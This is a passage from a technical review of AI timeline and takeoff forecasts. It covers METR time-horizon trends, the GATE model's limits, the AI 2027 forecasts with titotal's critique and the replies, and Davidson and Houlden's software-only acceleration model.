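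The first addition is a weak test of the software assumptions. It makes the planner treat each dollar of research spending as though it were worth, for example, ten cents. At a λ of 0.14, that lowers the progress the planner expects from a given budget by only 28%. (The technical paper's equation for this addition has the effect going in the wrong direction, apparently because a division is missing.)

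GATE also has numerical problems. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), written by one of GATE's authors, describes a model with more than forty parameters, a "clunky" solution method, and additions that can make it especially unstable. Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the parameters slightly and see whether the result persists.

The two reviewers criticised the software assumptions from opposite directions. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought the model effectively ignored superhuman AI, whether faster or better than people, and called this a fatal assumption. He couldn't tell how the model represented AI getting better at research, or returns falling near the limits of software. The equations do specify the falling returns, but they include AI's improvement at research only through higher output and spending. When he ran the website's 95th-percentile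 scenario, takeoff was much slower than in his own median forecast, and he suspected that no parameter settings would fix this.

Greenblatt also pointed out that *GATE* allocates no compute to research experiments, though he believed AI companies used more compute for these than for training or useful deployment. The planner divides effective compute only between training AI and running it. Including experiments would leave less for those two uses, but it would also let software research benefit directly from a larger stock of chips, so the effect on the forecast isn't obvious.

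Golub asked how much the conclusions would change if the apparently exponential growth of software efficiency were the early part of an S-shaped curve. *GATE* already bends the curve through its cap, but past data don't show where it should bend. He also doubted that a single fixed parameter could describe how human and AI work complement each other, since that relationship will probably change as AI improves.

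### One number for all software progress

Epoch AI acknowledges that *GATE* reduces all algorithmic progress to one dimension. A technique that makes AI cheaper to run may not help it do anything new, while a new architecture may make new tasks possible without saving much on old ones. In *GATE*, both raise S. Epoch AI says that important levels of automation could therefore arrive earlier or later than the model predicts, and that researchers don't yet understand how the two kinds of progress are related well enough to model them separately.

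A single number also leaves out limits on very large training runs. Epoch AI cites work suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely restrict training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. Under *GATE*'s default settings, full automation needs at least 10³⁰ physical FLOP of training, even if software has reached its cap and AI systems compute for as long as the model allows. That is within the range where the restriction could apply, but *GATE* cannot represent it.

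*GATE* also does not include scale dependence. If it did, the planner's huge chip purchases would also raise software efficiency, so the omission could matter more in *GATE* than in a model where compute keeps growing at its historical pace.

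## 2025: Task-horizon forecasts and the algorithmic progress hidden in them

Cotra, Davidson and Epoch AI all had to guess how much computation it would take to train AI that can do everything. In March 2025 METR published its time-horizon measurements, which let forecasters skip that step. The measured horizons rose in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, so forecasters could extend the line to whatever horizon they thought sufficient.

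### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. The longest take up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each AI agent tried each task about eight times.

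For each agent, METR fitted a curve of this form:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes people, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, its predicted success rate on five-hour tasks is 20%.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human completion times come from people who were new to the task. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A two-hour task is therefore closer to what a new hire can do in two hours than to what an experienced employee can.

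The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025). The best horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to get a central estimate of mid-2029 for AI with a horizon of one working month (167 hours).

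### The trend up to late 2026

The doubling time depends on which years and tasks go into the fit:

| Data | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 6.8 months | 3.4x |
| Late 2023 through 2024, SWE-bench Verified (a separate set of programming tasks) | 2.3 months | 37x |
| 2019 to 2025, January 2026 revision | 6.4 months | 3.6x |
| Since 2023, January 2026 revision | 4.3 months | 6.9x |
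| Since 2024, January 2026 revision | 2.9 months | 17x |
| METR's November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 10x |

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, largely because the new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5. The choice of tasks alone can therefore change the estimated doubling time by about a fifth.

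Horizons soon became too long for METR's existing tasks to measure reliably. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, by then at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours on those tasks are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks.

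The doubling times are more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is equivalent to only about four months of progress at the current pace.

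Equal multiples of the horizon aren't always equally hard, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's revised estimates put GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes and o3 at two hours, so models crossed this easier range between 2023 and early 2025. That probably explains some of the fast growth in those years. It can't explain the growth since then, because the best models were already past 30 minutes.

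### What a doubling contains

The trend's slope combines the effects of computation, research effort and better methods, so anyone who extends the line assumes that their combined growth will continue, even if the mix changes.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, separates the ingredients with this equation:

growth rate of horizon = γ × (growth rate of training compute + growth rate of S)

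S is software efficiency, as before. The elasticity γ is the percentage increase in the horizon for a 1% increase in effective compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated γ at 0.454 by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in a family share nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them mostly show the effect of compute.

As an example, take a seven-month doubling time and suppose that training compute grows 4x a year:

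1. Doubling the horizon takes 1/0.454, or 2.2, doublings of effective compute, which is a factor of 4.6.
2. In seven months, training compute grows by a factor of 2.25.
3. Software has to supply the rest, a factor of 4.6/2.25, or about 2.05. That is 3.4x a year.

Measured in orders of magnitude, computation accounts for 53% of the doubling and software for 47%.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker got their figure of 3.5x a year by applying the same method to METR's data and published estimates of training compute. The 95% interval runs from 1.9x to 37x, so the horizon trend constrains the rate of algorithmic progress only loosely. The interval does not account for the possibility that two families of open models are a poor guide to the best systems. The method does count improvements made after the main training run, which many measurements of algorithmic progress miss.

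The faster pace of 2026 makes the decomposition harder to believe. If γ is still 0.454, a doubling time of 3.6 months requires effective compute to grow about 160x a year. Training compute grows 4x a year, so software would have to improve about 40x a year. Alternatively, software still improves 3.5x a year and γ has nearly doubled, perhaps because developers now train models specifically for long tasks. Horizon data alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

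The two explanations lead to different forecasts. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, attributes the pace to developers spending a growing share of their computation on reinforcement learning. It expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that share is large. In November 2026, horizons were still growing about 10x a year, the rate the commentary had described.

### If growth in computation slows

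If growth in training compute fell from 4x to 2x a year and software progress didn't depend on compute, the seven-month doubling time would lengthen to nine and a half months. But researchers also need compute for experiments, and that compute would probably grow more slowly too.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that experiment compute is the only research input. In the long run, S then grows at r times the growth rate of experiment compute (r is about 0.9 in the example above). Halving the growth of all compute halves both terms in the equation, so the doubling time becomes 14 months. In their version where human researchers also matter and companies keep hiring, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

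| Effect of halving compute growth | Doubling time | Time from a one-hour to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 7 months | 4.3 years |
| Software progress unaffected | 9.5 months | 5.9 years |
| Software slows, but hiring continues | 13 months | 7.8 years |
| Software slows in proportion | 14 months | 8.6 years |

So the assumption about software matters more than the slowdown's direct effect on training. If computation stopped growing, the horizon would still double every 15 months in the second row but would eventually stop growing in the last row.

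Whitfill, Snodin and Becker then applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth continues at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. The model predicts a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown. There is also weak evidence in the Llama and Qwen data that the gains from extra computation shrink as models grow. Allowing for this lengthens the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% success from two years to seven.

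The dates are based on the seven-month trend, but horizons have since grown faster. A 27-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach one month in the autumn of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The delay would then apply to longer horizons. The model also assumes that AI researchers can't speed up software progress without more chips, so it can't be used to argue that a compute slowdown would prevent them from doing so.

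### The AI 2027 timelines forecast

In the April 2025 forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic, an AI system counts as a superhuman coder if an AI company could use 5% of its computation to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The time-horizon method starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. For the initial doubling time, Lifland and Jurkovic weighed METR's estimate of seven months for 2019 to 2025 against 3.5 months for 2024 onwards and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified. They settled on a median of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months.

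The two forecasters disagreed widely about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of work, while Lifland's was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought a six-month horizon on real work would be enough, but he multiplied that figure by 20 because METR's tasks are cleaner than real ones and its human participants were neither the best engineers nor familiar with the code.

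Some later evidence supports an adjustment of that size. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that the gap is growing. If so, a fixed multiplier is too optimistic.

Next comes the shape of the curve. In the exponential version, every doubling takes 4.5 months. In the faster version each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in the slower version 10% more. If T is the first doubling time, n doublings take:

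- nT on the exponential curve
- 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) on the faster curve
- 10T × (1.1ⁿ − 1) on the slower curve

Going from 15 minutes to 1.5 months takes about 10 doublings, and going to 10 years takes about 16. (A year here is 2,000 working hours.) With the median parameters, and before any help from AI, that gives:

| Curve | Lifland's probability | Jurkovic's probability | Time to a 10-year horizon | Time to a 1.5-month horizon |
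|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 45% | 50% | 73 months | 45 months |
| Faster | 45% | 40% | 37 months | 29 months |
| Slower | 10% | 10% | 168 months | 71 months |

On the exponential curve, the disagreement about the required horizon is worth 28 months. On the faster curve it is worth only eight.

Lifland and Jurkovic add a median of four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtract a little over one month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they have released.

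### Where software progress enters

AI systems should speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder, but not the supply of chips. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore apply the progress multiplier, v, only to the half of AI progress that they count as algorithmic. Compared with 2024, overall progress is:

pace = 0.5 + 0.5v

In Lifland's median case, v rises from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The 8.5 comes from the companion takeoff forecast, and it makes the pace at that point 4.75 times that of 2024.

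The assumption of one half agrees well with the 47% in the worked example above, and the forecast isn't very sensitive to it. At 55%, the final pace would be 5.1 times that of 2024. The path that v takes in between has a larger effect. Lifland meant the speedup, v − 1, to grow by a constant factor for each unit of progress, so that halfway to the superhuman coder v would be:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

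The code left out the subtraction and computed √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Overall progress at the halfway point therefore ran at about twice the 2024 pace instead of 1.4 times. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that this error shifted the median date by about nine months.

The size of the error follows from the formula. The table applies both versions to the paths to a 10-year horizon, leaving out the adjustments for cost and for unreleased models:

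| Curve | No AI speedup | Intended speedup | Speedup as coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 73 months | 48 months | 38 months |
| Faster | 37 months | 24 months | 19 months |
| Slower | 168 months | 109 months | 88 months |

With Lifland's parameters, the shape of the curve matters more than the speedup. Switching from the exponential curve to the faster one, without AI help, saves 36 months, compared with 25 months from adding the intended speedup to the exponential curve. With the parameters of Jurkovic, who required a shorter horizon and assumed a final multiplier of 5.5, the two savings are closer, at about 15 and 13 months.

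### titotal's critique and the reply

The error came to light after titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, published a long critique of the forecast in June 2025. Much of the critique concerns the faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the doubling times have a finite sum. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, at the end of 2028, regardless of the starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still gave 2026 as the most likely year. The forecast also treated the 10% as certain, although it is one of the most influential numbers in the model.

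titotal found the reasons for the curve weak. A recent speedup could be a blip or a switch to a faster steady pace, and many other curves also bend upwards. One supporting argument was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this makes growth look faster than it really is, and the forecasters withdrew the argument.

Finally, titotal ran the model backwards. With the assumed speedups included, the faster curve fitted METR's past measurements poorly, while the exponential curve fitted them reasonably well. The calculation also implied that early AI systems had made research slower than it would have been without AI.

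Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project replied in late 2025. They accepted the coding error and blamed it for most of the poor fit. With the correction, the faster curve matched past horizons much better and the exponential one matched them worse. They admitted that the faster curve's good fit was partly luck, since they hadn't tested it before publication. They also noted that the earliest measurements rely on a different set of very short tasks, so a model's fit to them should be given little weight.

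The forecasters defended the curve's shape and said they should have given the faster version more than 45% probability. An AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if such an AI is possible, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also argued that planning and correcting mistakes matter more in long tasks, and that these skills carry over from one long task to another. As for the nanoseconds, a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of doubling on this curve depends on the level of ability.

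That answers the nanosecond example, but the argument from infinite horizons shows only that the curve bends eventually, not that the bend begins at 15 minutes or that each doubling should take 10% less time. METR's data offer little support for an early bend. An exponential fitted the measurements up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which bends upwards in a similar way. Fithian found that above 30 minutes, difficulty for AI rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of human time, so each doubling was about as hard as the last over the range METR could test.

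The pace since then is mixed evidence for the faster curve. On that curve, the doubling time should have fallen from 4.5 months to 2.5 by November 2026, even without help from AI. METR's figure of 3.6 months is between the two and close to the 3.5 months that Lifland and Jurkovic cited for 2024 onwards. That looks more like a faster steady pace than continuing acceleration, although METR has changed its tasks in the meantime.

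### The medians and what moved them

Lifland and Jurkovic also forecast with a second method, benchmarks and gaps, which Lifland trusted more. It starts with the date at which AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks. It then adds the time needed to close seven remaining gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without clear feedback. The forecasters measured each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace, so the unit includes an assumption about algorithmic progress. Lifland's median estimates ranged from 1.4 months for handling several projects at once to 18 months for longer time horizons.

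In May 2025 Lifland revised both methods, in response to suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson:

| Lifland's forecast for a superhuman coder | April 2025 median (80% interval) | May 2025 median (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | February 2029 (April 2026 to 2052) |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | March 2030 (February 2026 to 2095) |

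In April, Jurkovic's median was 2027 with either method, while the professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave 2032 with the benchmarks-and-gaps method. When they allowed for factors outside the models, their medians were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch.

The appendix breaks the May revision down into separate changes, with approximate effects on the median:

| Change | Time-horizon method | Benchmarks and gaps |
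|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Chance of the faster curve starts lower and rises with the horizon | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
| Slower growth in the research workforce | No change | 4 months later |
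| New schedule for compute growth | No change | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about how fast doubling times shrink | 1 month later | 1 month later |

The largest change in both methods was to the equation for software progress. In the April version, a given level of AI ability multiplied the pace of algorithmic progress directly, however much software had already improved. In May, Lifland combined labour and computation into research effort and assumed, as Davidson had, that each doubling of cumulative effort brings the same amount of progress. Further progress therefore takes increasing effort, which offsets part of the speedup from AI.

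The May revision didn't correct the interpolation error, which the forecasters found only later. With the correction, the time-horizon method's median moves to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 is about 30%, compared with 55% in the original.

The appendix also compares versions of the model with and without each source of acceleration. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, AI speedups are important in both methods, but the shape of the curve matters much more in the time-horizon method. That makes sense, because the benchmarks-and-gaps method uses the curve for only one of its seven gaps.

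The AI Futures Project replaced the whole forecast with a new model in December 2025. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expected AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

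## April 2025: The AI 2027 takeoff forecast and its progress multipliers

The time-horizon forecast ends when a superhuman coder arrives. In the companion takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that this happens in March 2027, as it does in the AI 2027 scenario, and estimate how long it would then take to reach superintelligence if the supply of chips stayed fixed. Their median estimate is about one year.

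The forecast divides the human-only research time for each stage by a progress multiplier, which grows as AI gets better at research. It has no software efficiency term (S) and no halving time.

### The four milestones

- **Superhuman coder.** It takes over all the coding, as in the timelines forecast, but people still choose most of the experiments and interpret the results.
- **Superhuman AI researcher.** It does the best researcher's whole job, 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 times as many of them as it has human researchers.
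- **Superintelligent AI researcher.** Its lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one, on a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher's work is worth six times the median researcher's, this AI's work is worth 36 times the best researcher's, before counting its speed and numbers.
- **Artificial superintelligence.** It has a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

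| Milestone | Median date | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone (80% interval) | Calendar years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1 million) | 0.16 |
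| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 | – | – |

The three calendar times add up to about nine months, not thirteen, because medians of distributions with long upper tails don't add.

### Where the human-only years come from

The human-only years apply to a hypothetical company that has built a superhuman coder but can't use it for research. Its research staff doesn't grow, and none of its training runs can use more computation than the coder's did.

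For the first step, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered four cases. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, or nearly one, and a 25% chance that it only needs new training tasks that take no more computation to run, which would take people about two years. They gave a 30% chance that the training would need more computation, so researchers would first have to make it more efficient, and a 30% chance that researchers would have to solve a scientific problem, such as learning from less data. Each of the last two cases would take about five years. The forecast accounts for diminishing returns in this step only through the forecasters' intuitions about how long things take.

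The later steps use a formula. It assumes, like Davidson's model, that each doubling of cumulative research effort improves AI's research ability by the same factor. The calculation for the second step goes as follows:

1. When AI matches the company's median researcher, total research effort so far is about 10 years' worth at the 2025 pace.
2. People alone would need about 5 more years to get from there to a superhuman AI researcher. That brings the total to 15, an increase of 1.5x.
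3. The next gap is twice as large by definition, so the total has to grow by 1.5² = 2.25x, to about 34.
4. The difference between 34 and 15 is 19 years.

The interval is so wide because the formula magnifies the uncertainty about the 5 years. Changing the 5 years to 1 gives 2.3 years for the second step, and changing it to 25 gives about 390 years.

For the last step, the forecasters guessed that the gap was 1.25 times as large as the previous one. They counted a bit less than one previous gap for surpassing the best people in the whole field, and half a gap for extending the AI's skills to everything else. They raised the total to 1.5 because they expected returns to fall. The formula gives about 80 years with median inputs, and their simulation, which samples the full ranges, gives 95 years. They think the upper end of a million years is probably too high.

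### Where the multipliers come from

**5x for the superhuman coder.** Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding becomes about 100 times as fast. Research speeds up much less, because someone still has to decide what to test and wait for the experiments to run. They list five effects:

| Effect of fast, cheap coding | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Concentrating computation on the most important project | 1.5x to 3x |
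| Running smaller experiments | 1.2x to 2x |
| Wasting less computation on bugs and failed runs | 1.2x to 2x |
| Running more informative experiments | 1.1x to 1.5x |
| Blind spots shared by identical copies | 0.8x to 1x |

Multiplied together, these give 5.8x, which they rounded down to 5x.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast estimates a progress multiplier of 25x for the superhuman AI researcher. The same kind of breakdown gave 417x, but the forecasters rejected that as too high and relied on two other methods.

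One starts with researchers who work 30 times as fast, and so have a thirtieth of the computation for each hour of their work. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers said that with a tenth of their computation they would work at 60% of their current speed (the median answer). Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because frontier research uses more computation, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. That makes progress about 7 times as fast. They multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, and by about 0.5 for the loss of diversity, which gives 26x. (There is a small arithmetic error here. The extrapolation should give 26% instead of 22%, and the final figure would be about 30x.)

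The 2.5 comes from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company would make progress 6.25 times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The forecasters assumed that today's mix of researchers is halfway between the two, and took the square root of 6.25.

The other method uses interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes the scenario they considered, in which 30 copies of each employee work 30 times as fast. The researchers thought overall AI progress might then be 2 to 20 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland took 5x as the typical estimate, doubled it because only about half of progress comes from software, and multiplied by 2.5 for researcher quality, which gave 24x.

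The agreement between 26x and 24x is weaker evidence than it seems, because both use the same 2.5 figure and both rest on a few people's guesses. The 5x has even weaker support, since it comes entirely from the kind of breakdown that produced 417x. The five interviewees' answers show the same problem, as their estimates for separate effects multiplied to about 14x, nearly three times the overall figure they gave when asked directly.

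The survey also covered research taste alone, and the median difference between the best and the median researcher was 3.25x. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such jumps beyond the best human, and 3.25² is roughly 10, so the multiplier rises from 25x to 250x. The same reasoning would give another 18x for the last gap, but the forecasters reduced this to 8x to account for diminishing returns, which brings the multiplier to 2,000x.

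### The second step, worked through

The forecast interpolates the multiplier exponentially, so it rises by the same factor for each equal share of the 19 years' work. After a fraction p of the work, it is:

v = 25 × 10^p

Each small piece of work takes its human-only time divided by v. Adding up the pieces gives:

calendar time = 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10 = 0.30 years

That is about three and a half months, which matches the published figure. The average speedup is 64x, much closer to 25x than to 250x, because the slower first half of the work takes three-quarters of the time.

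The same formula gives 0.40 years for the first step and 0.16 for the last. (The published 0.3 for the first step is lower because it includes the 15% chance of no delay.) The table below uses these medians to show the effect of changing the assumptions.

| Assumption | Second step | All three steps |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 0.30 years | 0.85 years |
| Human-only times doubled | 0.59 years | 1.7 years |
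| All multipliers cut by a factor of three | 0.89 years | 2.6 years |
| Both | 1.8 years | 5.1 years |
| Multiplier never rises above 250 | 0.30 years | 1.1 years |
| Multiplier never rises above 25 | 0.76 years | 5.0 years |

The 2,000x multiplier hardly affects the forecast date of superintelligence. If the multiplier stopped rising at 250, superintelligence would arrive less than three months later than forecast. If it stopped at 25, the delay would be about four years.

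The simulation varies the human-only times but holds the multipliers fixed, so the published intervals are too narrow. The forecasters' own 90% range for the 25x, from the first of the two preferred methods, was 8x to 139x. If the multiplier still rises tenfold during the second step, that range alone stretches the step from under three weeks to eleven months. (The published 80% interval for this step runs from 0.04 to 56 years. The 56 is probably a misprint for about 6, since 380 human-only years give 5.9 and the forecast's 90th percentile for reaching the milestone is 2034.)

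Kokotajlo and Lifland also collected estimates from FutureSearch's professional forecasters, who thought people alone would need only 11.5 years for the second step but still expected it to take a calendar year. The forecasters must have assumed much lower multipliers.

### Implied returns and the missing cap

Dividing by a progress multiplier was a mistake in the original timelines forecast because it ignored how much harder progress gets as software improves. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland explains that the division works in the takeoff forecast because the human-only years already include this growing difficulty, and the multiplier compares AI with people who face the same problems at the same stage.

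The returns to research in this forecast are high. In the median case, 1.5 times as much cumulative effort takes AI from the level of a median researcher to that of the best, which the forecasters count as a fivefold gain. That implies an r of about 4, compared with the Davidson estimates they cite of 2 and, later, 1.2. Their r counts doublings of research ability rather than doublings of S, but they treat the two as comparable. The multipliers imply that returns fall during takeoff, to about 2.8 in the second step and 1.7 in the third. Progress keeps accelerating because both values are above 1.

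Their main reason for a high r is that most estimates measure progress "down", by how much less computation new methods need to match an old system. They would also measure it "up", by how much more computation old methods would need to match a new system. That number could be far larger, and for some abilities old methods might not be enough with any amount of computation. The argument is reasonable, but nobody had measured r that way, so it doesn't show that 4 is a better value than 2.

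The improvement in software efficiency (S) implied by the forecast depends heavily on r. Cumulative research effort grows about elevenfold between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. That would improve S only about 20-fold at Davidson's 2023 value for r of 1.25, but about 15,000-fold at an r of 4. If the lower r is right and a 20-fold improvement is not enough to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, the forecast's human-only times are far too short.

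The forecast states no cap either. Kokotajlo and Lifland call *GATE*'s limit of 10,000 far too low and note that Davidson's model defaults to 10¹². They agree that the multiplier must level off somewhere, but are very uncertain where. Their best guess is well above 1,000x, because the best researchers are so far ahead of the median that human research taste doesn't seem to be approaching a limit.

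### Objections and replies

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that speedups this large require AI to accelerate nearly every part of the work. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits how fast the whole can go. If 1% of the work takes as long as before, the whole can't go more than 100 times as fast. AI development includes collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and some of this may be hard to automate.

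The takeoff forecast had anticipated this objection. It argued that an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of research even if running them, which is half of the work today, went no faster. According to the post, however, this argument treats progress as the product of two factors, when many different activities contribute to it.

In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the critic withdrew the argument after Greenblatt explained that the milestones refer to AI's weakest relevant skill, so a superhuman AI researcher has to be good at whatever would otherwise hold research back. This answers the objection to the multipliers but makes the milestones harder to reach, and the critic said the human-only times might need to be longer. Four years is a short time to go from excelling at coding to excelling at everything AI research involves.

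Fixed compute is a harder problem. Most of the researchers Forethought interviewed thought the time experiments take to run would be the main constraint, and one said experiments already had to wait for compute. On the first multiplier, Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* argues that even if AI made a company's staff five times as productive, progress would speed up by much less than five times, because it also depends on chips and data. The article illustrates what the scenario's final speedup of 2,500x might require: choosing experiments 10 times as well, learning 5 times as much from each, avoiding bugs that waste half of them, and using 25 times less compute per experiment.

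Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that their multipliers already allow for scarce compute, which is why a 30-fold increase in working speed yields a multiplier of only 7. They expect most of the further gains to come from research taste, which gets more out of the same experiments.

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, defend large multipliers by imagining three companies with the same total computation. The first has 800 mediocre researchers working for one week, the second has 4,000 ordinary researchers working for a year, and the third has 200,000 of the best researchers working for 50 years. They argue that if the second would make progress at least ten times as fast as the first, the third should have a similar advantage over the second. Their best guess is about 20x, close to the forecast's 25x.

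They consider several reasons why the comparison might fail. In farming, for instance, a hundredth of the water would ruin a crop, but a hundred times as much would hardly help. They doubt that AI research is like this, because it has kept advancing while the computation it uses has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012. That is some evidence that research doesn't need a particular balance of people and chips, but it comes from a period when chips were becoming more abundant, and takeoff would make them scarcer relative to labour. The thought experiment mostly shows that anyone who expects a small speedup needs a reason why labour will matter less in future. Economists have since tried to estimate how much labour matters from company data.

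The other main objection is that the forecast is a chain of guesses. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that the guesses mostly build on one another, so the result deserves less confidence than any single step. In the comments, the forecasters replied that surveys had heavily informed the multipliers, and that a larger unpublished survey had given similar results. They considered the forecast flawed but better than any earlier evidence they had. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition, because there isn't enough evidence to do otherwise.

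The surveys don't help estimate the human-only times. Lifland told AXRP that these were the method's biggest weakness because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. One commenter on the LessWrong post thought the multipliers were too high and the human-only times somewhat too long. The commenter expected these errors to partly cancel, with takeoff somewhat slower than forecast.

The forecast also assumes that a company can use each software improvement immediately. AI Futures later changed its model to account for the training needed to apply improvements, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. By the time of the podcast, Lifland's median estimate was that reaching superintelligence would take two years from an automated coder, a somewhat lower starting point than the forecast's. He gave about a 20% chance that it would take more than ten years.

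## August 2025 to 2026: Models of software-only acceleration

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast set no cap on progress, and the pace it predicted depended on guesses about how long people would need to do the same work. A few months later, Davidson and Houlden returned to the growth equation and asked what it implies once AI does all AI research and the supply of chips stops growing.

Their model starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which makes research labour 900 times as large. From then on, labour grows in proportion to software, while experiment compute stays the same. The results depend mostly on three parameters and less on a fourth, p.

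| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the cap (OOM) | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p (λ × labour's share of research input) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

This r already accounts for fixed compute. Its median of 1.2 is the ratio of λ = 0.6 to φ = 0.25, which is 2.4, multiplied by a labour share of one half.

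Davidson and Houlden also measure software in an unusual unit, in which one doubling is any improvement worth as much as running twice as many AI researchers. They estimate that doubling training efficiency is worth two such doublings, because it makes AI smarter as well as cheaper. They also estimate that training efficiency has recently doubled about every six months, so software in their unit has doubled about every three months.

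### The evidence for the ranges

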